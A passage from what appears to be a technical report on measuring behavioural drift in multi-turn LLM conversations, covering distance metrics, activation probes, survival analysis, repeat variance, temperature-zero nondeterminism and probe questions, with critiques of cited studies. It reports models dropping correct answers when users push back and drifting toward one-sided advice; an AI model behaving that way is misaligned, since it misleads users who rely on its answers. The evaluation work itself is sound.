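If one of the four risks rises by 0.02 per turn while the other three keep the same average, the true displacement after nine steps is 0.18, which may be large enough to matter. But the average step change rises only from 0.133 to 0.134, and the average path length from 1.20 to 1.21.

The effect is so small because drift accounts for only 2% of the expected squared step change, which is the square of the true change (0.0004) plus 2dσ² of noise (0.0200). A stability rule based on the average step change, like the one Jamshidi and colleagues propose, would hardly distinguish this model from one that does not drift.

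Displacement gives a clearer signal because the true change accumulates from turn to turn, while the noise does not. By the tenth turn, the measured displacement averages about 0.22, compared with 0.133 without drift. A single conversation is still weak evidence, because only about half of conversations with this much drift exceed 0.218, the level that 5% of conversations without drift exceed by chance.

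More conversations help, but the order of the calculations matters. If the evaluator calculates the step change in each of 25 conversations and then averages the results, the average becomes more precise but stays close to 0.134, because every distance already contains the noise. If the evaluator first averages the 25 risk profiles at each turn and then measures the distance between the averages, the noise floor drops to a fifth, about 0.027, which makes a displacement of 0.18 easy to see.

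Averaging the profiles first lets opposite changes in different conversations cancel. Averaging the squared displacements instead prevents this, and subtracting 2dσ² removes the average contribution of noise. In this example, the average squared displacement is 0.0524, and subtracting 0.0200 leaves 0.0324, the square of 0.18. However, this method requires a good estimate of σ, and the result can be negative when drift is small.

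### Distances that do not use risk scores

Some researchers measure drift without scoring risks at all. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared each tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation. At every turn they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next tokens:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

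Here q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives token y, and p(y) is the reference model's probability. The divergence is 0 if the two models' probabilities are identical. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the tested model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% and the reference model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.37. If the models swap probabilities, it is 0.51, so the result depends on which model is the reference.

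This method compares probabilities instead of single sampled replies, so it avoids some of the randomness in word choice. But it measures disagreement between models, so the divergence may not change if both become less cautious at the same rate, and it may be large if they express the same advice in different styles. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1 is an imperfect reference and also use a text similarity score and a judge model.

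The divergence is also hard to calculate between models from different developers, because they split text into different tokens. The paper does not explain how it matched their probabilities. GPT-4.1 should have almost no divergence from itself, and the text gives a value below 0.05, but a chart shows about 0.7. Dongre and colleagues also use "drift velocity" to mean the change in divergence from one turn to the next, which differs from displacement divided by the number of turns.

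Evaluators can also turn each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A common measure of the distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. This needs no list of risks, so it can pick up changes that the evaluator did not anticipate. But a reply about holidays is far from a reply about HR even if the model is equally careful in both. The opposite instructions "Tell HR about your friend's part" and "Don't tell HR about your friend's part" share almost all their words and may have similar embeddings. Sakhawat and colleagues exclude computer code and formal logic from their framework for a similar reason, since changing a single character can reverse what a program does.

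Researchers with access to a model's weights can instead measure drift in its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces while processing text. They can look for a direction that separates, say, careful replies from careless ones, and then calculate how far each turn's activations lie along it. If h is the list of activations and w is the direction, the score is w·h, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Because the score has a sign, its change between turns shows whether the model moved towards careful behaviour or away from it.

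*Goal-Drift Probes* uses a related method to predict when an agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, will fail. Simple classifiers used the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct during tasks in a simulated household to predict failure three steps ahead. They scored a failing run higher than a successful one in 98.9% of pairs. To test whether the classifiers had merely learned to recognise late steps, the researchers removed the information about step number that a linear method could detect. The figure was still at least 93.9% in every layer of the model.

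Such a score covers only what its direction represents. A direction for carefulness could miss a growing bias towards one colleague, and it may not track carefulness reliably in conversations unlike those used to find it. Most outside evaluators cannot use the method on commercial models because they have no access to the activations.

### Scores that can only rise

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* introduces the Intent Drift Score, which combines signals about meaning, structure and time to track how far a conversation has moved from what the user wanted. The score is "prefix-monotone", which means that adding turns to a conversation can never lower it. The paper reports a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings and earlier detection than BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of how many words two texts share. (Sakhawat and colleagues use the same abbreviation, IDS, for the distance between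 a model's average behaviour and a chosen target.)

A score that never falls is useful for an alarm, because a serious lapse still affects it even if the next ten replies are harmless, but it can't show recovery. Path length never falls either, nor does the highest displacement so far, which in the workplace dispute would stay at 0.94 after the bot had fixed the note.

Random variation can also raise such a score, which never falls, so longer conversations may score higher without any drift. If people also rate long conversations as further off course, a high correlation between the score and human ratings may partly reflect length. A convincing comparison would therefore use conversations with the same number of turns.

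### Time to the first failure

An evaluator can record the turn at which a model first fails instead of measuring a distance. A failure might be a wrong answer, a broken instruction or a displacement above some limit. With a limit of 0.5, the chatbot in the workplace dispute fails at the third turn.

Some conversations end before the model has failed, so their failure time is unknown. Leaving them out would make the model look worse than it is, while treating them as permanent successes would make it look better. Medical researchers use survival analysis for the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study. The method counts each conversation until it ends and then removes it from the calculation, which statisticians call censoring.

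Survival analysis uses two linked quantities. The hazard h(t) is the probability that a model fails at turn t if it has not failed before. The survival probability S(t) is the chance that it gets past turn t without failing:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If 10 out of 100 conversations fail at the first turn and 18 of the remaining 90 fail at the second, the hazards are 0.10 and 0.20, and S(2) = 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

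Drift towards failure would appear as a rising hazard. A falling survival curve isn't enough to show it, for much the same reason that a growing path length isn't. A model with a constant 5% chance of failure at every turn will have failed in about 40% of conversations by the tenth turn.

A falling hazard is also ambiguous, because it can occur even when no conversation becomes safer. Suppose that half of the conversations have a 50% chance of failing at every turn and the other half have a 2% chance. The overall hazard falls from 0.26 at the first turn to 0.18 at the second and 0.12 at the third, because the vulnerable conversations fail early and drop out.

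*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies survival analysis to 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The benchmark, from *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025), has 700 questions in 39 subjects. After a correct first answer, up to eight follow-up messages pressed the model to change its answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or by telling it that most people disagree. The first reply that was inconsistent with the correct answer counted as the failure.

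Li, Krishnan and Padman used embeddings to measure how much the user's messages changed. Large jumps between consecutive messages were associated with earlier failure. For GPT-4o, the hazard of failure was about 4.7 times as high for each additional unit of distance (the hazard ratio). A larger total distance over the conversation, though, appeared to protect models, with estimated survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. They concluded that models adapt to gradual change.

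Both measures describe the user's messages, not the model's replies, so they don't measure drift in the model's behaviour. The follow-ups also came from eight fixed templates, so a large jump may only reflect the type of message, such as an insult after a neutral question.

The protective effect also has a simpler possible explanation. The survival times come from a statistical model that uses one summary of the distances for each conversation. If that summary adds up the distances only until the failure, longer-lasting conversations will automatically have larger totals. The paper also reports the opposite pattern. In the quarter of conversations with the largest total distance, the median time to failure was 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group.

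The paper also tests an early-warning system that estimates the chance of failure in the next two turns. It gave a warning before 76% of failures, with a median lead of two turns, and raised at least one false alarm in 19% of conversations that never failed. A simpler alarm based only on the distance between messages caught 62% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 32%. These figures come from 140 conversations, but the fifth of the data set aside for testing should contain over 800, because with at most nine turns per conversation the full dataset must contain more than 4,000.

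The accuracy scores are also in doubt. Each score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25. At the eighth turn, one type of survival model scores exactly 0.000 while another scores about 0.45, much worse than the constant prediction. The evaluation may have counted every conversation as a failure by the eighth turn, including those that survived, which would make the comparison between the statistical models unreliable.

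This approach ignores everything after the first failure, so a model that corrects itself at the next turn gets the same result as one that stays wrong. The benchmark's own measure, Position-Weighted Consistency, accounts for recovery and gives more weight to stability in the early turns.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 84,540 runs of eight older models. The experiment adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat immediately or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, the model could either wait or take one marshmallow, which ended the run. Waiting to the end earned two marshmallows, and taking one early counted as a failure.

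The researchers varied whether the model could see what other agents did, whether it had to question itself before deciding, and what age and liking for marshmallows its instructions gave it. This produced 64 combinations for each model. They estimated the effects with the formula:

log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = αₜ + Xβ

The term Xβ contains the effects of the model and the experimental conditions, which apply from the start. Only αₜ describes how the hazard varies with the step during the run.

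The assigned character had by far the largest effect. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of failure at each step by 8.65, and playing an older person multiplied them by 5.60. Characters with no particular feeling about marshmallows had 0.26 times the odds of failure of those who craved them. Requiring self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and seeing other agents made no detectable difference.

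Bogdanov and colleagues report that 17.6% of runs ended in failure, including 6.2% at the first opportunity. Their count of 14,025 failures is 16.6% of all runs, so the 17.6% is probably an average across the experimental conditions. They also give a median time to failure of 17 steps. This can't be the median over all runs, because more than four-fifths never failed. It doesn't fit the failed runs alone either, because if half of them had failed at step 17 or later, the average survival time over all runs would be well above the reported 16.5 steps.

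GPT-4o-mini produced only 15 of the failures that the researchers classified by stated reason, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced 4,545. The researchers also describe three patterns in the hazard over time. It stayed low throughout for GPT-4o-mini, was concentrated in the first few steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and was high at the start for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, then rose again after about step 14. One table places Qwen3-235B in the low-hazard group, but the appendix places it in the early-failure group.

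The early peak may come from mixing conditions with very different risks, since runs with a child who craves marshmallows would tend to fail first and disappear from the later steps. This would not explain the late rise, because losing the vulnerable runs would push the hazard down. But each prompt told the model how many of the 20 minutes had passed, so the model may have responded to the stated time rather than the accumulated conversation. Testing the model with the same stated minute but without the earlier steps could distinguish these two explanations.

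## What repeated-input testing measures, and what it cannot show

All the measures described so far need an estimate of how much the scores vary by chance, which repeated-input testing provides. A small spread across the repeats is not evidence that the model will behave consistently throughout a conversation, because the test never changes the context.

### Spread in one context, movement between two

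As before, m(y) is the risk profile of a reply y, and μ(c) is the expected risk profile in context c. Repeated-input testing estimates the repeat variance:

V(c) = E[‖m(y) − μ(c)‖²]

Drift compares the expected profiles in two contexts:

Drift from turn 1 to turn t = ‖μ(cₜ) − μ(c₁)‖

V(c₁) does not measure drift, and either can be large when the other is zero. But repeat variance determines how many repeats an evaluator needs. If a score has standard deviation σ in both contexts and the evaluator runs k repeats of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/k). With σ = 0.06 and k = 20, that is about 0.019, so a true shift of 0.05 would usually be detectable.

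Running a whole conversation again from the start is a different procedure, because the contexts diverge along with the replies. For a single score, the variance at turn t across such reruns has two parts:

Var(mₜ) = E[V(cₜ)] + Var(μ(cₜ))

The variance across reruns is the average variance within each context plus the variance due to differences between the contexts that the runs have reached. Suppose that by the third turn of the workplace dispute, half the runs have an expected one-sidedness of 0.60 and half have 0.80, depending on how the bot first replied. If the standard deviation within each context is 0.05, the standard deviation across reruns is √(0.05² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.11. An evaluator who used 0.11 as the noise level would overestimate the repeat variance and might miss real drift.

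Reruns can diverge quickly from the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes live reruns of AI agent tasks in which 52 of 56 model calls came after the rerun had diverged from the original sequence of requests. Only about one call per rerun task could be compared with the original.

The term "drift" can also mislead. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses it for variation that arises when a model runs on a provider's servers, which this report calls repeat variance.

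### Four test cases

A model that always gives the same reply to the same input can still drift during a conversation. For example, twenty repeats of the workplace user's opening question might all score 0.10 for one-sidedness. When the evaluator asks the same question after nine turns in which the user has complained about the other colleague, all twenty repeats might score 0.70. The repeat variance is zero both times, but the model has drifted by 0.60.

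A noisy model may not drift at all. Its scores for the opening question might range from 0.05 to 0.30 and average 0.17, with the same range and average nine turns later. In a single conversation, it could still score 0.05 at the first turn and 0.30 at the tenth, and someone who saw only that conversation might conclude that the model had become six times as one-sided.

Asking the same question again inside one conversation differs from repeated-input testing because the context now contains the question and the model's first answer. The model may copy that answer, which makes the scores look more stable than they would be in fresh conversations. It may also treat the repetition as a sign that the user was dissatisfied and change its advice. Because the answers are not independent, their spread does not estimate the repeat variance.

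An evaluator can save a conversation up to the user's tenth message and send that exact history twenty times in separate requests. This is still repeated-input testing because the context is the same each time. It estimates the average score at turn ten and the variance across repeats. Measuring drift also requires a comparison with an earlier turn, and any difference may still come from the last message rather than the history before it.

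Re-sending the exact input a model received may not reproduce its original reply. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports re-sending three saved requests to a hosted model with the same random seed and a temperature of 1.0. A seed is a number that should make the random draws repeatable. None of the four comparable pairs of replies matched, while a server the researchers controlled reproduced all 34 calls. The hosted sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed, but the result shows why one replay isn't enough.

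### Rerunning, rewording and rescoring

Researchers use "consistency" and "stability" for the results of several procedures, which measure different things:

| Procedure | What stays the same | What the spread includes |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the model | The entire context | Variation in the replies and in the scorer |
| Rewording the prompt | The intended meaning | The effect of wording, plus the variation from rerunning |
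| Rescoring a reply | The context and the reply | Variation in the scorer alone |

Rescoring the same reply lets an evaluator separate the model's variation from the scorer's. If the two are independent, their variances add. Suppose reruns have a standard deviation of 0.06, and rescoring one reply has a standard deviation of 0.04. The model's standard deviation is then √(0.06² − 0.04²) ≈ 0.045. A fixed rule, such as a list of refusal phrases, has no rescoring variance.

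In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of both rerunning and rewording prompts. They offered models a choice between a gamble, with a 50% chance of 20 tokens (here an imaginary currency) and a 50% chance of nothing, and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. They presented each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. They used the choices to estimate the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that the model treats as equal to the gamble. A model that maximizes the average payoff should switch from the gamble to the sure payment at about 10 tokens.

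Mikaelson and colleagues define "sampling stability" as the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same, and "perturbation stability" as the largest difference in the certainty equivalent between versions of the prompt that ought to be equivalent. They changed the order of the options and the format of the answer, and presented the sure amounts either together or in separate conversations. They also wrote 37 versions with different wording and 31 with an extra sentence that should not matter, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer. For these last two sets, they left out the most extreme fifth of the results.

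The results for four recent models, in tokens, were:

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard deviation) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

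A higher number means more variation, so these metrics measure instability despite their names. By these figures, Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models on every measure, but the paper reverses this and describes it as substantially more stable than the others.

The rows are not directly comparable either, because the first is a standard deviation and the others are ranges, which tend to grow with the number of versions. Suppose 0.312 is the standard deviation of estimates that each use all 50 runs. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.35 between two versions and an average range of 0.53 among three. With many versions, the middle 80% of estimates would span about 0.80. In that case, the order of the options and whether the amounts appeared together clearly affected Claude Opus 5, but rewording had hardly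 any effect. If 0.312 is instead the standard deviation of single runs, the noise in an average of 50 is about 0.044, and every effect in the Claude Opus 5 column is well above chance.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models vary so little because they calculate the average payoff, which gives the same answer whatever the wording. This stability may not extend to other situations. Gemini 3.8 Flash barely varied on the first question, but in a separate test with dollar amounts, it would give up about 5% of the average payoff to avoid a $10 gamble and roughly 15% when the stakes were $10 million. Both tests used single questions, so they don't measure drift across turns.

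Rerunning one wording many times cannot reveal what another wording would have produced. Suppose an evaluator uses W wordings and runs each R times. If σ_w is the standard deviation between wordings and σ_r the standard deviation between reruns, the average score has a variance of:

σ_w² / W + σ_r² / (W × R)

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across wordings and 0.10 across runs of the same wording, the average of twenty runs of one wording has a standard deviation of 0.102. Running each of twenty wordings once takes the same number of calls and reduces it to 0.032. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study in which increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

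The problem is smaller for drift, because the evaluator subtracts one average from another. If a wording raises the one-sidedness score by 0.10 at both the first and the tenth turn, its effect cancels. But a wording may also affect how strongly the earlier conversation influences the answer, so a shift found with one wording may not occur with others.

### When the scorer is the weak point

Two benchmarks from 2026 reached very different results about their scorers. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about images, and GPT-5-mini rated the replies from 1 to 5 for safety or helpfulness. As a check, GPT-5-mini scored identical outputs from five models three times. The standard deviations ranged from about 0.003 to 0.066, so rescoring hardly changed the results.

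However, these are standard deviations of benchmark averages. If the rating of one conversation varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 1,000 conversations would vary by only about 0.016. The ratings can therefore be good enough to compare models but too noisy to show that one model's behaviour changed between two particular replies. Similarly, the average human and GPT-5-mini ratings differed by at most 0.04 on a sample of 50 cases, but averages can match even when the raters disagree about individual cases.

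*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. The researchers tried to measure drift from turn to turn but gave up. Three clinicians rated 492 replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe and judged whether each was fit to send. Their agreement (Fleiss' κ) was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. The researchers withdrew the ratings and used them in no result. Models met an average of 68.5% of the weighted criteria in multi-turn conversations and 74.2% in single-turn ones, but without usable ratings of each turn, the researchers could not attribute the gap to drift.

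The statistic κ corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. κ can be low even when raters usually agree, if one label is much more common than the other. If two clinicians each label 95% of replies safe, they will agree on 90.5% by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so actual agreement of 91% gives a κ of only 0.05. Rein and colleagues found this effect elsewhere in their data. Clinicians gave the same verdict on 92.8% of the criteria about disclaimers, but κ was only 0.274 because models so rarely included one. Rein and colleagues do not report the raw agreement for the turn ratings, which could also have been high.

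The ratings would still be useless for locating drift, because the clinicians would disagree about which replies were unsafe. In the example, they agree that most of the conversation was safe, but each flags 10 replies in every 200 and only one of those replies is flagged by both.

The same clinicians reached a κ of 0.64 on the final replies, where they checked specific criteria such as whether the reply named a crisis line. They agreed most on criteria about identifiable content and least, at 75.1%, on whether the model had recognised the user's distress. Rein and colleagues think that some clinicians wanted the reply to acknowledge the distress explicitly while others accepted a reply that acted on it, because the guidelines did not specify which was right. Evaluators of drift would probably do better to ask specific questions about each turn than to ask whether it is safe overall.

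Consistent scores can also be wrong. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, repeatedly asked eight models to list the rules, conditions and other parts of a fixed prompt. The average overlap between a model's lists ranged from 39% to 96%. When Sarkar compared the lists with the correct annotations, the models ranked differently on accuracy than on consistency. A scorer that never detects one-sided advice would pass any rescoring test and would report no drift in the workplace dispute.

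### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

Evaluators still need repeats when they set the temperature to zero, so that the model always writes the most probable token, because this doesn't guarantee identical replies to identical prompts. The Adversarial Moral Stress Test relied on the setting to make replies identical. Many current services don't allow it.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested fourteen commercial deployments (seven models, each reached through two services) in October 2026. The models judged whether documents about blood glucose meters satisfied a requirement. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times on each of two consecutive days. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Only the two Claude Haiku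 4.5 deployments ran at temperature zero.

Every deployment gave different replies to at least one prompt, and twelve changed their verdict at least once. On the first day alone, GPT-6 Luna changed its verdict on 18 of the 70 prompts through Microsoft's Azure service. Even at temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on four prompts through Anthropic's service, though on none through Amazon's. Suzuki points out that five matching replies are weak evidence of stability, because they rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

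Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed its verdict within a day, but one or two of its verdicts, depending on the service, differed between the days. An evaluator who tested the opening turn on Monday and the tenth turn on Tuesday could mistake such a change for drift. Alternating between the two turns on the same day would prevent this. Waiting also risks losing access to the model, as providers withdrew four of the eight models in Sarkar's study within ten weeks.

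Some services accept a temperature setting without returning an error, although it has no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, quotes documentation in which DeepSeek says this about its reasoning model. The researcher sent that model the same question twice at temperature zero and received the same correct answer with two different derivations.

Repeated runs can produce different text but the same score. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each produced between 3 and 10 distinct versions of a program when given the same prompt 50 times at temperature zero. The differences were cosmetic, such as variable names and spacing. Rein and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, across three runs at temperature 1, never repeated its exact text on any of the 652 tasks it always answered, but gave blank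 replies at the same turns every time on 46 others. The repeat variance therefore depends on what is scored. On those tasks, it would be zero for whether the model replied and could be large for a measure of wording.

### Rounding, batches and near-ties

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010.

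A server normally processes requests from several users together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't control. It affects how the chip divides up the sums, and therefore the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies variation in batch size as the main reason identical requests get different replies at temperature zero. The company asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

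Suzuki confirmed the effect on a server running Gemma 4 31B with eight requests in progress at once. With the order of addition fixed, all 350 replies matched those from a run that sent one request at a time. Without a fixed order, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the verdict varied on five. Fixing the order made the run 18% slower.

Hardware and number formats also affect results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. With a 32-bit format, it was zero. Models that reasoned at length varied more than the others, because one early difference can change all the text that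 follows.

Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues show a case where one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. This small change made "have" the more likely token, so the two replies continued differently.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities across 50 runs for several models and chips. The probabilities hardly varied when they were close to 0 or 1, but varied noticeably between about 0.2 and 0.8. This is because, with two possible tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their raw scores changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. The effect is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99.

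Temperature zero still reduces the noise considerably. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, uses it because the remaining variation affects only the few items where two options are almost equally likely. Safety evaluators may be especially interested in those items, though, because a borderline request is likely to produce a near-tie between refusing and complying, and a slight drift could change the outcome.

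### Why small wording changes still matter

Removing the random draw can make a model look more sensitive to wording, and does not make it less sensitive. Suppose one token determines whether the workplace bot writes a one-sided note, and the probability of that token is 45% with one wording and 52% with another. The share of one-sided notes then rises by seven percentage points at temperature 1, but from 0% to 100% at temperature zero.

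Testing at temperature zero can also misrepresent drift. If the probability of a one-sided note rises from 45% to 52% over ten turns, the model's behaviour appears to reverse completely. If it rises from 5% to 45%, nothing appears to change, although at temperature 1 the bot would write nine times as many one-sided notes.

Didenko and colleagues cite an argument by Miller that lowering the temperature may only convert variance that repeats can reduce into variance that they can't. For example, a set of yes-or-no prompts might have probabilities of "yes" spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the variance between the prompts' true probabilities is 1/12, and drawing a single answer to each adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. More repeats shrink the 1/6. At temperature zero, each prompt always gives the same answer, so the variance between prompts is the full 1/4, and only more prompts can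 make the average more precise.

The average can also shift. In another example that Didenko and colleagues cite, it moves from 2/3 to 3/4 because always choosing the likelier answer exaggerates an existing preference.

Yuan and colleagues recommend running the model several times at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars. If evaluators can do only one run at temperature zero, they advise using 32-bit calculations, which users of a hosted model usually can't choose. To measure drift, an evaluator would need repeated runs at both conversation depths, with several wordings of the same question.

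## Separating the model's change from the change in its prompts

Repeated runs at two depths of a conversation can show that the average risk score changed, but not whether the history or the latest message caused the change. These causes are hard to separate when later requests are also riskier, as in the workplace dispute and the Adversarial Moral Stress Test.

A change in the model's risk profile can also be the right response to a riskier question. If a user first asks how a medicine works and later asks how much of it would be dangerous, a careful model may add warnings or decline, so its refusal score should rise.

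### From "the scores moved" to "the model drifted"

Let μ(h, q) be the expected score when the model reads history h and then the latest message q, and let ∅ mean no history. The change between the first and third turns has two parts:

μ(h₃, q₃) − μ(∅, q₁) = [μ(h₃, q₃) − μ(∅, q₃)] + [μ(∅, q₃) − μ(∅, q₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the history on the third request, and the second is the difference between the two requests. Suppose the request for the HR note scores 0.55 in a fresh conversation and 0.70 after the earlier messages. The history then accounts for 0.15 of the rise in one-sidedness from 0.10 at the first turn to 0.70 at the third, and the change of request accounts for the other 0.45. A definition of drift as any change in μ(cₜ) includes both parts, but only the 0.15 shows that the conversation changed how the model treats a given request.

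The effect of the conversation history may also depend on the question. If earlier messages only matter when a request is borderline, for example, they might add 0.15 to the score for the HR note and nothing to the score for the opening question. An effect measured on one question may therefore not hold for another.

The conclusion that a conversation changed the model's behaviour for the worse rests on several premises, and each needs its own check:

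| Premise | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The average score changed | Chance | Repeated runs at both depths |
| The scorer applies the same standard to early and late replies | The scorer reacts to length, style or garbled text | Human ratings of replies from both depths |
| The latest message did not cause the change | A riskier request | A fixed probe question |
| The user's information did not justify the change | New facts that call for a different answer | The same information in a single message, or a probe to which the facts are irrelevant |
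| Nothing else changed along with the history | A different model, setting or test date | A paired baseline in which one factor differs |

To attribute the change to the user's pressure, an evaluator also has to rule out that the model would have changed in the same way without it. Varying the instructions given to both the model and a simulated user can test this.

An experiment alone cannot settle whether new facts justify a change in the model's behaviour. Evaluators can reduce later arguments by writing down in advance which scores should change in a test conversation, and in which direction.

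### Probe questions

A probe question is a fixed question asked at different depths of a conversation, so that only the history before it differs. Li and colleagues used probe questions in their 2024 test of standing instructions. After each conversation ended, they went back to every round, replaced the simulated user's message with the probe question and had the tested model answer it. The later rounds kept their original messages, so neither the probe nor its answer entered the main conversation.

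The probe for the instruction to reply in French was a question about what a tourist does in London. Some probes made the instruction harder to follow, such as when a bot told to be joyful had to describe its most disappointing experience. Li and colleagues also repeated the test with a simulated user that had no instruction of its own, and concluded that the simulated user's instruction had not caused the drift.

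In the workplace dispute, the user may have said by the tenth turn that one colleague shouted at the other, and fair advice about the quarrel should perhaps take that into account. A probe could instead be about two strangers at another company. The user's facts have nothing to do with the strangers, so they cannot justify the change if the advice about them also becomes more one-sided. However, this probe would miss a bias that applies only to the user's friend.

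A probe can also interrupt a conversation. At the tenth turn, the model may react to the sudden change of subject, which can't happen at the first turn. An evaluator can estimate this effect by asking the same probe after an equally long conversation about something harmless, such as holiday plans.

Answers at different depths of the same conversation share much of their history, so they are not independent. The 2024 test produced about 1,600 probe answers from 200 conversations, each probed at eight depths, but the effective sample size is closer to 200.

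### The same information in one message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse when a user reveals a task gradually. They took about 600 instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces. The tests covered six skills: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, describing tables and summarizing documents.

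In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, then gives the facts separately. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will give three hours instead of five.

The model received each instruction in three forms: the original in one message, all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, and the pieces spread across turns, with at most one new piece per turn. The list contains the same rewording as the multi-turn version, so its results show how much of the loss the rewording could explain.

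GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and chose each next piece to suit the conversation, for example to answer a question from the tested model. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the user had no pieces left. The model's best answer counted, which favours the multi-turn version because it allows several attempts. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each form on 15 models at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. In a sample they inspected by hand, simulation errors disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of cases.

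Laban and colleagues summarize the result as a fall from 90% to 65%. Averaging all the models and tasks in their results table gives only about 66 for the original instructions and 40 for the multi-turn version, so the 90% and 65% probably cover only some of the results. On average, models lost 39% of their single-message score. They lost only about 5% with the bulleted list, so rewording explains little of the loss.

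They then divided the loss into two parts. For each instruction, they calculated:

Aptitude: A = 90th percentile of the ten scores

Unreliability: U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Average aptitude across all instructions was 16% lower in the multi-turn versions than in the originals, while average unreliability was 112% higher. The gap between a model's good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points.

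In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues illustrate the difference between aptitude and unreliability with a model whose average falls from 90% to 60% on ten pass-or-fail instructions. If the model now always passes six and always fails four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it instead passes each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten and always fails the tenth, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

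The split between aptitude and unreliability can hide large changes in performance on pass/fail tasks, which make up four of the six. With ten runs and the usual percentile calculation, any instruction that a model passes between two and eight times has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model went from eight passes to two on every instruction, neither measure would change. A small fall in aptitude therefore does not show that a model is nearly as capable in conversation, and the average score is still needed.

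Lowering the temperature did not solve the problem. Laban and colleagues tested two models with different settings for the model and the simulated user, and measured unreliability:

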